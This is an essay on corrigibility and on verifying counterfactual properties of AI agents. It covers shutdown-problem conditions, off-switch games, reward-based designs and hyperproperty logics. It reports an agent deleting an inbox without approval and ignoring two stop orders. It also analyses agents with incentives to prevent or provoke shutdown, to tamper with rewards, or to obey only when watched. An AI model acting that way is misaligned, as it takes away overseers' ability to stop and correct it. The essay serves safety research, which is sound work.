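# Corrigibility and other counterfactual properties as targets of verification

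## What corrigibility is and what it would mean to verify it

An AI system is corrigible if it lets authorised people stop, correct or modify it, and does not work against them when they try. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility*, with future systems in mind that would be capable enough to resist programmers trying to shut them down. Part of its appeal is that developers can aim for it without first specifying everything that humans value, which is why Nayebi (2026) describes it as a "universally neutral" target. But calling a system corrigible is a claim about how it would act in situations that may never have arisen, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish such a claim by proof, by testing or by looking inside the system.

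In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can take actions in the email and other accounts people connect to it. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting the whole inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand.

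The agent probably lost Yue's instruction to wait. A language-model agent has a limited working memory, and when that fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail. Yue thinks the size of the inbox triggered this. It is less clear why the two stop messages had no effect. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a fixed response to a bare "stop", so her wording may have mattered.

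The day before, Yue had some evidence that the agent would stop whenever she told it to. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she had tried it on a smaller "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. But more trials like that would only have given her more evidence about small inboxes. To support a claim about any situation, she would have needed to settle what counts as stopping, what counts as a request and which situations she meant, and then to find a method that covers situations nobody has tried.

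### The five conditions

Soares and colleagues worked with a simplified agent that has a shutdown button. Its programmers have given it a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and it picks whatever action has the highest expected score. The programmers suspect that they got the function wrong, which is why they want the button. In plain words, the five conditions are these:

1. The agent stops when asked.
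2. It does not try to prevent the request.
3. It does not try to provoke the request.
4. It creates successors and helper agents only if those also obey shutdown requests.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its task.

A numerical example shows why conditions 2 and 3 are needed. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 points to the agent, and that the programmers will press the button with probability one half if it leaves them alone. By giving up 1 point on the task, it can ensure that they never press, or ensure that they do. Let *r* be the score it gets for shutting down on request. Leaving the programmers alone brings 5 + *r*/2 on average. Preventing the press brings 9, so the agent will prevent it whenever *r* is below 8. Provoking the press brings *r* (the lost point comes from the task, which no longer counts), so the agent will provoke it whenever *r* is above 10. In both cases the agent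 would still shut down if the button were pressed, so condition 1 holds throughout. Soares and colleagues prove the general result: a shutdown reward set too low gives the agent an incentive to prevent the press, and one set too high gives it an incentive to get the button pressed, possibly by doing something alarming.

Condition 4 is needed because a capable agent can write software and delegate. In one example from Soares and colleagues, an agent runs a construction project and writes the program that controls the heavy machinery. If the machinery ignores the shutdown signal, stopping the agent achieves little. Yet making every piece of software stoppable takes time and effort that, under condition 5, should go to the building. Soares and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much the agent should spend on this. Giving it absolute priority would not work, because the agent might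 pour its resources into repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Even condition 1 is hard to state precisely. If the agent halts every crane the moment the signal arrives, it may endanger the people underneath. If it first takes down any half-built structures, part of the agent has to keep running for hours or days.

Not everyone accepts the list as it stands. Soares and colleagues also give a broader definition, under which a corrigible system refrains from deceiving its programmers and tends to repair a broken safety measure, or at least to report it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, proposes a narrower definition. He starts from a three-part version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (shut down when the button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, otherwise pursue goals competently). He replaces the button with a request, however delivered.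 He drops the ban on causing a request, because an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe arguably ought to encourage people to shut it down. He also makes the whole requirement relative to named circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different ones.

There is also disagreement about whether AI systems will resist shutdown by default. The older argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach if a system stays on, so a system that pursues goals well will tend to resist shutdown unless someone designs the tendency out. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh a goal that staying on would serve. The older argument therefore needs premises about what the goals are and how much each one weighs. If he is right, resistance is less certain, but an operator still cannot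 use either argument to determine whether her particular system will stop.

### From a sentence to a specification

A useful example is an agent small enough to write out in full. It receives *n* yes-or-no features of its situation, then either stops or continues. The first feature is "yes" when an authorised person has asked it to stop. The others might record whether the task is nearly done, whether a supervisor is logged in, or whether the inbox is large.

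A *policy* is the rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has seen so far. The toy agent's policy is a table with one row for each combination of features, $2^n$ rows in all. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, including people, tools and other systems. For the toy agent, it is whatever sets the features. A *run* (formal texts say "trace") is one complete record of an agent's interaction with an environment. For the toy agent, that is one row and the action that followed. A *specification* is a written statement of which runs are acceptable. *Verification* establishes, by proof or exhaustive check, that the system meets its specification, whereas *testing* tries a sample of cases and observes the results.

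With three features the table has eight rows, and the request is present in four. Someone who wants to verify condition 1 looks at those four and is finished. There are 256 possible policies for this agent, of which 16 stop in all four rows, and exactly one of those 16 also continues in the other four, as condition 5 demands. With 30 features the request is present in about 537 million rows, and a machine that checks a thousand a second needs six days. With 60 features the same machine needs about 18 million years. Exhaustive checking is then out of reach, and what remains is either to reason about the rule that generates the table or to sample from it. (If the code reads "if the first feature is yes, stop" and does nothing else beforehand, one line of reasoning covers every row, however many there are.)

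Agents built on language models take in thousands of words at a time, so their tables are larger than any of these, and they have no comparably short rule to read. Researchers mostly test them on a sample of inputs. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) define a shutdown test by a task, a recorded run of that task, the agent under test, a shutdown request, and the position in the recording at which the request arrives. They cut the recording off at that point, insert something like "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task.", and log whether the agent halts. Seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions come to 63,000 evaluations. This sample is large by the field's standards, but it covers only three collections of software work and six wordings of the request.

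The claim that Yue would have liked to make has a different form:

> For every environment *e* in class *E*, every run of policy *p* in *e* satisfies *C*.

*C* is the specification, for instance "if an authorised request arrives, the agent has halted within ten steps". The guarantee covers "every run" because the same agent may, by chance, act differently on two occasions in the same environment. *E* is the class of environments in which the guarantee is supposed to hold. A run in which no request arrives satisfies this *C* trivially, so if *E* contains no environment with a request, the guarantee is true of any agent and therefore worthless. *C* also has to define who is authorised. Biyani and colleagues give the agent a way to check a cryptographic signature on the request, and in a separate experiment they plant fake shutdown requests in files that the agent reads, which it should ignore.

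This form suits condition 1 best, because the record of a run shows whether a request came and whether the agent stopped. Conditions 2 and 3 fit it less well. Whether an agent prevented a request depends on what the operator would have done if the agent had behaved differently, and the record of a single run does not contain that. The toy agent cannot break these two conditions, because nothing it does changes its own features.

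The weaker kind of claim, which testing can support, is about probability:

> If one draws environment *e* at random from distribution *D*, the run of policy *p* in *e* satisfies *C* with probability at least 1 − *d*.

If the agent stops in all of 3,000 situations drawn from *D*, we can say with 95% confidence that *d* is below one in a thousand, because an agent that failed at that rate would pass all 3,000 tests only about one time in twenty. For many purposes this is good evidence. But for the toy agent with 30 features, if all request situations are equally likely, a bound of one in a thousand still allows more than half a million situations in which the agent doesn't stop, and the bound doesn't identify them. They could be scattered harmlessly, or they could be exactly the situations with a large inbox. The value of *d* also depends on *D*, so it no longer applies if the agent moves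 to a workplace where large inboxes are common, or if somebody hostile picks the situations. A claim about every environment in *E* would still hold however the distribution over *E* changed.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that his design is exactly corrigible in a single round of a game in which a person can switch the agent off. For many rounds, with components that learn from data and agents that spawn further agents, he instead proves a bound on the probability of violating any of the safety criteria, provided that the learning and planning errors are small.

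### Why a disposition is more than an "if, then"

Corrigibility is a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do. An if-then sentence does not completely capture a disposition. Philosophers showed this over much of the twentieth century, mostly with examples about glass and sugar, and their results also apply to corrigibility.

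In elementary logic, "if a request comes, the agent stops" is true whenever no request comes, so it is true of every agent that nobody has yet told to stop. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with the word "soluble". His rule was that if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts, this leaves open whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble.

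So philosophers turned to counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. They arrived at the *simple conditional analysis*, on which a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and an agent meets condition 1 of corrigibility if it would stop when asked. For the toy agent, this means that every row with a request has the right entry, including the rows that never come up.

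In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the conditional analysis of dispositions. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that senses an approaching conductor and at once makes a dead wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis counts it as live, though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. That wire is live while nothing touches it, but it would not conduct if something did. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish straight away when put to the test. He also answers the complaint that such devices are fantasy. A fast circuit-breaker is one if the effect in question is a current that lasts long enough to kill, because the breaker can cut the current off before then.

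Finks are easy to build in software. A monitoring program could watch an agent and, whenever a shutdown request arrives, replace the agent's instructions with a single command to halt. This agent would stop if asked, but without the monitor, the same agent, with the same code and training, would ignore the request. It resembles the dead wire. The software version of the reverse cycle is an agent that has a standing instruction to obey stop requests but receives a request attached to so much text that the instruction drops out of its working memory. Yue's accident was close to this. She had told the agent to wait for her when it went through a full inbox, and if her explanation is right, going through the inbox removed that instruction from its memory.

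Lewis proposed a repair based on the internal property that, together with the blow, causes a fragile glass to break. He calls this property the causal basis. In his revised analysis, a thing has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property such that, if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept that property long enough, the two would together cause the response. This correctly counts the wire on the reverse-cycle fink as live. The analysis still fails when something masks a disposition without removing it. For example, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material keeps its molecular structure when struck but does not break. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that Lewis's version handles finks but fails on masks, and offers a further amendment.

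Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis instead. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, rather than whenever it is struck, and that it would break if struck without packing. Lewis answers that dispositions belong to the thing itself. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to cast a protective spell if anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of its neighbours, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too, although it would not break if struck.

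These views differ on what a verifier has to examine. On Choi and Gundersen's view, corrigibility belongs to an agent in its surroundings, including the monitor, so a guarantee lapses when someone moves the agent elsewhere. On Lewis's view, corrigibility depends on something inside the agent, which even a complete check of its conduct would not identify. An operator who only wants the deletions to stop can rely on the conditional alone, as long as *E* covers everything the agent will meet. If the agent might meet situations outside *E*, the causal basis of its corrigibility matters too.

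For example, suppose one copy of the toy agent has the rule "stop when the request feature is yes" and a second copy has the rule "stop when the supervisor feature is yes". If the two features always have the same value in *E*, the copies behave identically there, and a verifier who checks every row of *E* will pass both. But when a request arrives with no supervisor logged in, the first copy stops and the second carries on. A system that stops only when there are signs of a test works like the second copy. Definitions of corrigibility can also be read in terms of either what the agent does or what it aims at, including the one in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them".

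### Five views on verification

Some researchers hold that developers can guarantee corrigibility by design, choosing an agent's objectives so that the conditions for corrigibility can be proved within a stated model. Others would express counterfactual conduct as a relation between runs (a hyperproperty), such as two runs that differ only in whether the request arrives, and check that relation directly. A third group points to proofs that no general checker can exist. Among these is Nayebi's result that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after an attacker has tampered with it, meaning that no single program can answer correctly for every agent. Sceptics about behavioural evidence argue, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) does, that a system's behaviour under sampled conditions is not enough to identify the disposition that produced it. Others point to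 automated vehicles and hold that a well-chosen and sufficiently broad set of test scenarios can justify relying on a system that nobody has proved safe.

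## The view that corrigibility can be guaranteed by design

Some researchers want to reason about goal-directed agents without checking each situation in turn, as one can with the toy agent's one-line rule. They choose the objective that the agent maximises, then prove that interfering with a shutdown request never scores better than leaving it alone. Such a proof also covers kinds of interference that nobody has thought of, which testers cannot look for. The approach suits conditions 2 and 3 (not preventing a request and not provoking one) because these concern things the agent might have done, and a proof about an objective has to compare all the available actions.

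### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is defined as getting the best result for the person.

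Suppose the robot gives probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and probability 0.4 to −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational person allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one. So the robot should wait. In general, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\},$$

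which comes to 4 here, the smaller of 6 and 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. So even a robot that is 99% sure of its action gains nothing by disabling the switch.

The argument works only if the robot treats the press as evidence about *U*. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of what acting is worth, and waiting would never be strictly the robot's best option.

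Real people are somewhere in between. In the example, let the person make the wrong choice with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*p*, which beats acting only if *p* is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, *p* has to be below 0.05. This robot therefore defers only to someone who is wrong less often than it is. Sometimes we want that, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' case of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off. But the incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. A robot that is certain about *U* will wait only for a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar result for a different model, in which a robot without uncertainty disables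 its switch if the person is not fully rational.

Developers could try to make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but, past a certain point, makes it less useful. They also found that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the agent knows something the person does not

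In the original game the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code brings both players the same payoff:

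| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and she answers the same way, the average payoff rises to 7/4, which is the unique optimum. So the assistant sometimes acts without asking the person, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

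Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer, at no loss, if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. If the person knows nothing that the assistant doesn't, it never needs to defer. Between these cases, giving the person more information, for example through better monitoring, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always waits if the person sees only the leading digit. If she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

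Communication helps if it is unrestricted. If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, she can approve exactly the two good combinations. The average payoff is then 2, the highest possible, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting. But Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding a single message to the assistant's vocabulary turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

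I think this is a serious problem for any design in which the agent defers because the person's answer is informative. What the agent and the person each know is a fact about the environment that varies between deployments, and developers mostly don't control it.

### Five heads and three gaps

Nayebi instead rewards deference directly. He begins with a negative result, Proposition 1, about agents that maximise the sum of a single reward, discounted so that later rewards count for less. The environments contain an "off" action, after which the reward is 0 forever, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one, and catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. The agent avoids "off" whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it tampers whenever it can. In some of these environments it also passes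 through a catastrophe to reach a large reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions of corrigibility across this class of environments.

His own design has five separate scores, which he calls heads:

1. **Deference**: +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or for switching itself off.
2. **Switch access**: 0 if the predicted chance that the off switch works stays the same, and negative if it changes.
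3. **Truthfulness**: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact**: 0 if the agent leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and down to −1 if it doesn't.
5. **Task**: ordinary usefulness, somewhere between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$. The weights also have to satisfy three conditions:

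$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \quad \text{(W1)}$$
$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \quad \text{(W2)}$$
$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5 \quad \text{(W3)}$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is a negative number that stands for the impact penalty. The proof works only if it is the mildest nonzero penalty that can occur.

According to Theorem 1, in a single round of the partially observable game, every optimal policy for this agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has minimal impact, and does its task as well as it can within those limits. The proof is an exchange argument that compares any policy that sometimes acts without approval with a second policy that waits in those cases but is otherwise the same. If the second policy always scores higher, the first is not optimal.

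For example, let *B* = 1 and $c_{\min}$ = −1, and let the weights be 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that waits scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, which happens when it lies, has maximal impact and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, which happens when it tells the truth, has no impact and succeeds perfectly. Switching from acting to waiting therefore always gains at least 3 points. Among agents that wait, truthful ones score at least 8 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 8 and lying ones score at most 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, so telling the truth also gains at least 3 points. Among agents that wait and tell the truth, those without impact score at least 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 and those with impact score at most 8 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 10, so avoiding impact gains at least 1 point.

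This argument doesn't depend on what the agent or the person knows, or on whether the person is rational, so the results of Garber and colleagues don't affect it. That is an advance on the off-switch game. The drawback is that this agent would also wait for the toddler's approval. In the file-deletion example it would always wait, but it could also tell the person which code it has, so it need not lose anything by waiting.

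Developers can't write down these heads exactly, and would have to train a system to estimate them. Theorem 2 covers this case. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest gap, over all possible histories of the game, between the learned total score and the true one. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best achievable true score, and let $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$. Every failure costs at least one of the margins. If the total shortfall is small, then, failures must be rare:

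$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right).$$

With margins of 3, 3 and 1 the bracket is 5/3, so an error of 0.01 gives a failure probability of at most about 1.7%. This is currently the best argument for guarantees by design, because it replaces an open-ended question about what an agent might do with a question about how accurately a system has learned five quantities. Nayebi regards the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of getting enough of the right data.

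### What the theorems take for granted

In the game, if the person answers "off", the agent is off. The model excludes an agent that asks, receives a refusal and carries on regardless. Theorem 1 therefore shows that the agent will ask, but assumes that it will then obey. Yue's agent violated that assumption when it ignored two messages telling it to stop.

Read literally, Proposition 1 also applies to the proposed solution. A weighted sum of five heads is one number, and in an environment with a tampering action the agent could replace that number like any other. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because its game has no such action. Nayebi would hard-wire the heads to keep them out of reach, and he treats an attacker who overwrites them as a separate problem. This division is reasonable, but it means the theorem assumes the heads are out of reach, which the engineering has to ensure.

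The low-impact step has a different kind of gap, because its proof needs a truthful message with no impact to exist. The proof compares an agent that sends such a message with one that has some impact. But the penalty depends on the state the agent predicts after the person replies, so an approved action that permanently changes something also seems to count as impact, however the message is worded. W3 is also sensitive to how finely developers measure impact. With $c_{\min}$ = −1, the penalty is all or nothing, and the impact weight must be more than twice the task weight. If the mildest penalty were −0.1, the impact weight would have to be more than 20 times the task weight.

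The assumption about error matters most for verification. $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is a maximum over all histories, so a guarantee for every situation requires learned heads that are accurate in every situation. The original question therefore remains, now as an assumption about what the heads have learned. Suppose the deference head is perfect except when the inbox is large, where it scores acting without approval as +1 instead of −1. With a weight of 8, the total is then off by 16 points in those histories. The bound on the failure probability exceeds 100, so it is worthless, even if large inboxes come up once in a million tasks.

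An average error would be much easier to estimate by testing than a maximum, but it could mislead, because the agent chooses its actions by maximising the learned score and so favours histories where that score is too high. Those histories may be rare in the test data and common once the agent starts optimising. Nayebi suggests proxies that developers could build with current language models, such as the probability of producing a stop token for deference and benchmarks of factual accuracy for truthfulness. These may be good proxies on average, but nobody has a method for bounding their worst-case error over all the texts a language model could encounter.

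The guarantee is harder to obtain with more than one round. Theorem 3 covers *T* rounds with a discount factor γ, so that a reward one round later counts γ times as much. The agent might give up points now to gain more later, and the proof rules this out by requiring that its total possible gain in later rounds be smaller than each of the margins. With the weights from the example, the score in one round can range from −21 to 21. The requirement becomes 42γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ has to be below 1/43, which means the agent gives very little weight to later rounds.

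Other choices of weights allow a slightly larger γ. Nayebi puts the limit on γ at 1/3 when $c_{\min}$ = −1, but that seems too high. The four safety weights have to be in descending order, which keeps the low-impact margin below a quarter of the largest possible score and so forces γ below 1/9. For larger γ he recommends clipping the rewards, but he doesn't work out how. Scaling all the rewards down would not help, since the margins would shrink in the same proportion.

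The bound on the failure probability also grows with the number of rounds, by a factor of about 1/γ for each one. Take γ = 1/50, which the example's weights allow. With an error of 0.01, the bound is about 8% for one round and above 100% for two. To get back to 1.7% over ten rounds, the error would have to be around $10^{-18}$. (With no error at all, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.)

Two other parts of Theorem 3 are weaker than they seem. One bounds the chance that a meter for gradual loss of human control, which runs from 0 to 1, ever passes one half. Over ten rounds that bound is about 99%, so it excludes almost nothing. The other guarantees that the agent does more good than harm, but it holds despite some error only if the agent's expected usefulness in its worst round exceeds *B*, which is impossible by definition. The single-round version avoids this problem. If the agent's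 average usefulness when nothing goes wrong is 0.5, then with the example's weights the guarantee holds for errors of up to 0.2, provided that the person shuts the agent down whenever its action looks harmful.

The proof for one round is convincing, but the proof for many rounds depends on conditions that no useful agent is likely to meet. The many-round case matters because agents like OpenClaw take many steps per task. A better bound may well exist, because the proof assumes the worst about all later rounds at once, but the current bound is not a sound basis for trusting agents with long tasks.

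### Paying the agent for being stopped

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) describes a safety layer that developers can add to an agent that maximises a utility function. The layer builds on an older idea, utility indifference. When somebody presses the button, it adds a correction to the agent's score equal to the difference between what the agent expected from carrying on and what it can expect after the press. In the earlier example with the 10-point task, this means setting the shutdown reward at exactly 10. The agent then loses a point by preventing the press and gains nothing by provoking it.

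A correction of 10 works only if it is exactly right, so the layer calculates the correction from the agent's own expectations instead of having the programmers guess. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, roughly those without forces strong enough to break it, and that the agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proof assumes that the agent maximises an explicit utility function and that the layer is in place from the start. Under utility indifference, an agent that receives what it expected to earn can also gain by convincing itself to expect more, a weakness Soares and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version.

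### Letting the agent say no

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) first gives the agent a way to refuse updates, such as a change to its goal or a shutdown, without penalty. The agent then has no reason to disable the shutdown button or deceive its programmers, because it can simply refuse. To remove the incentive to refuse, Hudson changes the reward for each action to the value the agent predicts under its original goal *if it refused updates*, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, so it doesn't plan around what happens after the update.

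Suppose the task is worth 10, accepting updates earns a bonus of 2, and unplugging the button loses 1. The agent gets 12 if it does the task and accepts updates, 10 if it does the task and refuses them, and 1 less in either case if it also unplugs the button. It therefore does the task, leaves the button alone and accepts the update. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include preventing updates for its own sake, and that it doesn't reduce performance as long as no update arrives.

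Proposition 1 does not apply to this design because the proposition requires an agent that gives later rewards some weight, and this agent considers only its immediate reward. Prediction errors also cannot make the agent prefer refusing to accepting, because the same prediction enters the reward for each and the bonus favours accepting. The predictions still have to be right about whether unplugging the button wastes effort.

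The argument assumes that someone has built a refusal mechanism the agent can use without loss, and that interfering with the proper channel causes the agent some loss, since otherwise it would be indifferent between interfering and not. The claim about performance also requires the world to respond to the agent in the same way whichever goal it has, apart from the chance that an update fails to go through. That requirement fails if people treat a stoppable agent differently from an unstoppable one, though Hudson expects such differences would mostly favour the stoppable one.

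He also tested the idea in small gridworlds, which are simulated mazes. In one, the agent had to cross a tile that sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time, but it could first press a button to disable the tile. In the two settings where the tile was active, agents trained with the transformed reward accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as the tile sent the signal. Agents trained in the standard way accepted it in 6% and 8% of runs.

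For comparison, Hudson hard-coded obedience into some agents, so they had no way of refusing. In the setting where only the legitimate tile was active, these agents pressed the button that disables the tile in 80% of runs and accepted shutdown in under 2%. They always satisfied condition 1 but usually violated condition 2.

### Agents with no view about how long they run

Thornley proposes to change the agent's preferences instead of its rewards. He starts from a theorem about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. As Thorstad sets it out, the theorem has six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it cares about the outcomes of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Such an agent will act on whatever preference it has between the outcomes,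 so it will prevent shutdown if it prefers to stay on.

That leaves the option of an agent that has no preference either way. Thornley proposes to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of an agent's activity until it stops. The agent prefers earning more to earning less over ten steps, and likewise over a hundred, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any hundred-step one. This differs from rating them as equal, because then one extra coin in either trajectory would make the agent prefer it. Lacking a preference is more like being unable to choose between two careers, even when one of them offers a slightly higher salary. Thornley derives from this and some further conditions that the agent will choose as if it could not affect the odds of being shut down at any given time, so it will not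 give up anything to change them.

Hudson objects that very unlikely events can lead an agent to choose badly if it ignores the odds of running for different lengths of time. Suppose one plan earns 10 whether the agent runs for a day or a year, and another earns nothing in a day and 1,000 in a year. If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of running for a year, the first plan is worth 10 on average and the second is worth 1. An agent that gives the two lengths equal weight values the second plan at 500 and chooses it. Whether this problem is fatal to the design depends on the weights the agent gives to different lengths, which the design leaves partly open.

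Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tested whether training can produce such preferences in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). Their agents collected coins in gridworlds and could press a button to delay shutdown. The reward for coins shrank each time an agent repeated a trajectory length within the same series of episodes, so the best strategy was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible at each length. The agents learned to do both. Thorstad also cites later work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who got near-optimal results in gridworlds with the same kind of reward. These experiments are encouraging evidence that agents can learn this pattern of choice. The step from choosing lengths at random to having no preference between them, and from there to leaving the button alone in a much richer environment, still relies on the theory.

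I expect a guarantee by design to be weakest in practice at that step, because the theorems describe agents that do what is optimal for their objective, and trained agents sometimes don't. In Hudson's maze, one group of agents received a reward of 128 for accepting a legitimate shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal. The optimal policy was to accept the shutdown and, if the signal failed to come, to step back onto the tile until it did. After training, these agents accepted shutdown in about 9% of runs and otherwise mostly walked to the goal. This failure was harmless, since nobody wants an agent that seeks out its own shutdown. But it happened in a maze with two tiles and two buttons, and somebody who had read only the reward function would have predicted the opposite behaviour.

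## The view that counterfactual conduct can be written as a relation between runs

Some specifications make no assumption about an agent's goals. One example is the claim that an agent that stopped while somebody was watching would also have stopped if nobody had been. This claim compares the watched run with another in which nobody watches and everything else is the same. A log of only the watched run would look identical for an agent that always obeys and one that obeys only when watched.

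*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proves a version of this for AI systems that do research. For any recorded run and answer, there are two agents that both produce exactly that record but respond differently to some change in the evidence. A grader who sees only the original run therefore can't tell whether the answer depended on the evidence. To find out, the grader has to change the evidence and run the agent again.

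### Requirements on runs and requirements on systems

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of requirement. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. One example from the paper is "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". An inspector can check the runs one at a time and reject any in which a write follows a read. Condition 1 of corrigibility can be checked the same way.

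A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is represented by the set of all its runs. Suppose a contract requires the mean response time over all runs to be under a second. This requirement can't be written as a trace property, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Any trace property, however, can be written as a hyperproperty.

The hyperproperty that matters most here is noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined for computers shared by people with different security clearances. It requires that deleting every command from high-clearance users would change nothing that low-clearance users see. Whether a run is acceptable therefore depends on whether the system also has a matching run without the secret commands. Noninterference can be applied to an agent by treating whether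 the agent is being tested as the secret, and its conduct as what the low-clearance users see.

### Two formulas

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic for writing such requirements in a form that software can check. It extends an older logic that describes one run at a time, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". HyperLTL adds "for all runs" (∀) and "there exists a run" (∃) and gives each run a name, so that a formula can compare runs. In the formulas below, *L* marks what is public and *H* marks what is secret.

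*Observational determinism* is the requirement

$$\forall \pi.\ \forall \pi'.\quad \pi[0] =_{L,\text{in}} \pi'[0]\ \rightarrow\ \pi =_{L,\text{out}} \pi'.$$

Any two runs that start with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs at every step. A program fails this condition if it copies a secret into its public output. It also fails if it never copies the secret but outputs 1 when the secret is 0 and 0 otherwise.

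This is too strict for a system that makes random choices, since two runs with the same inputs can differ by chance. *Generalised noninterference* allows for chance:

$$\forall \pi.\ \forall \pi'.\ \exists \pi''.\quad \pi =_{H,\text{in}} \pi''\ \wedge\ \pi' =_{L} \pi''.$$

For any two runs, there is a third run with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. Any public inputs and outputs that occur could therefore have occurred with any secret inputs.

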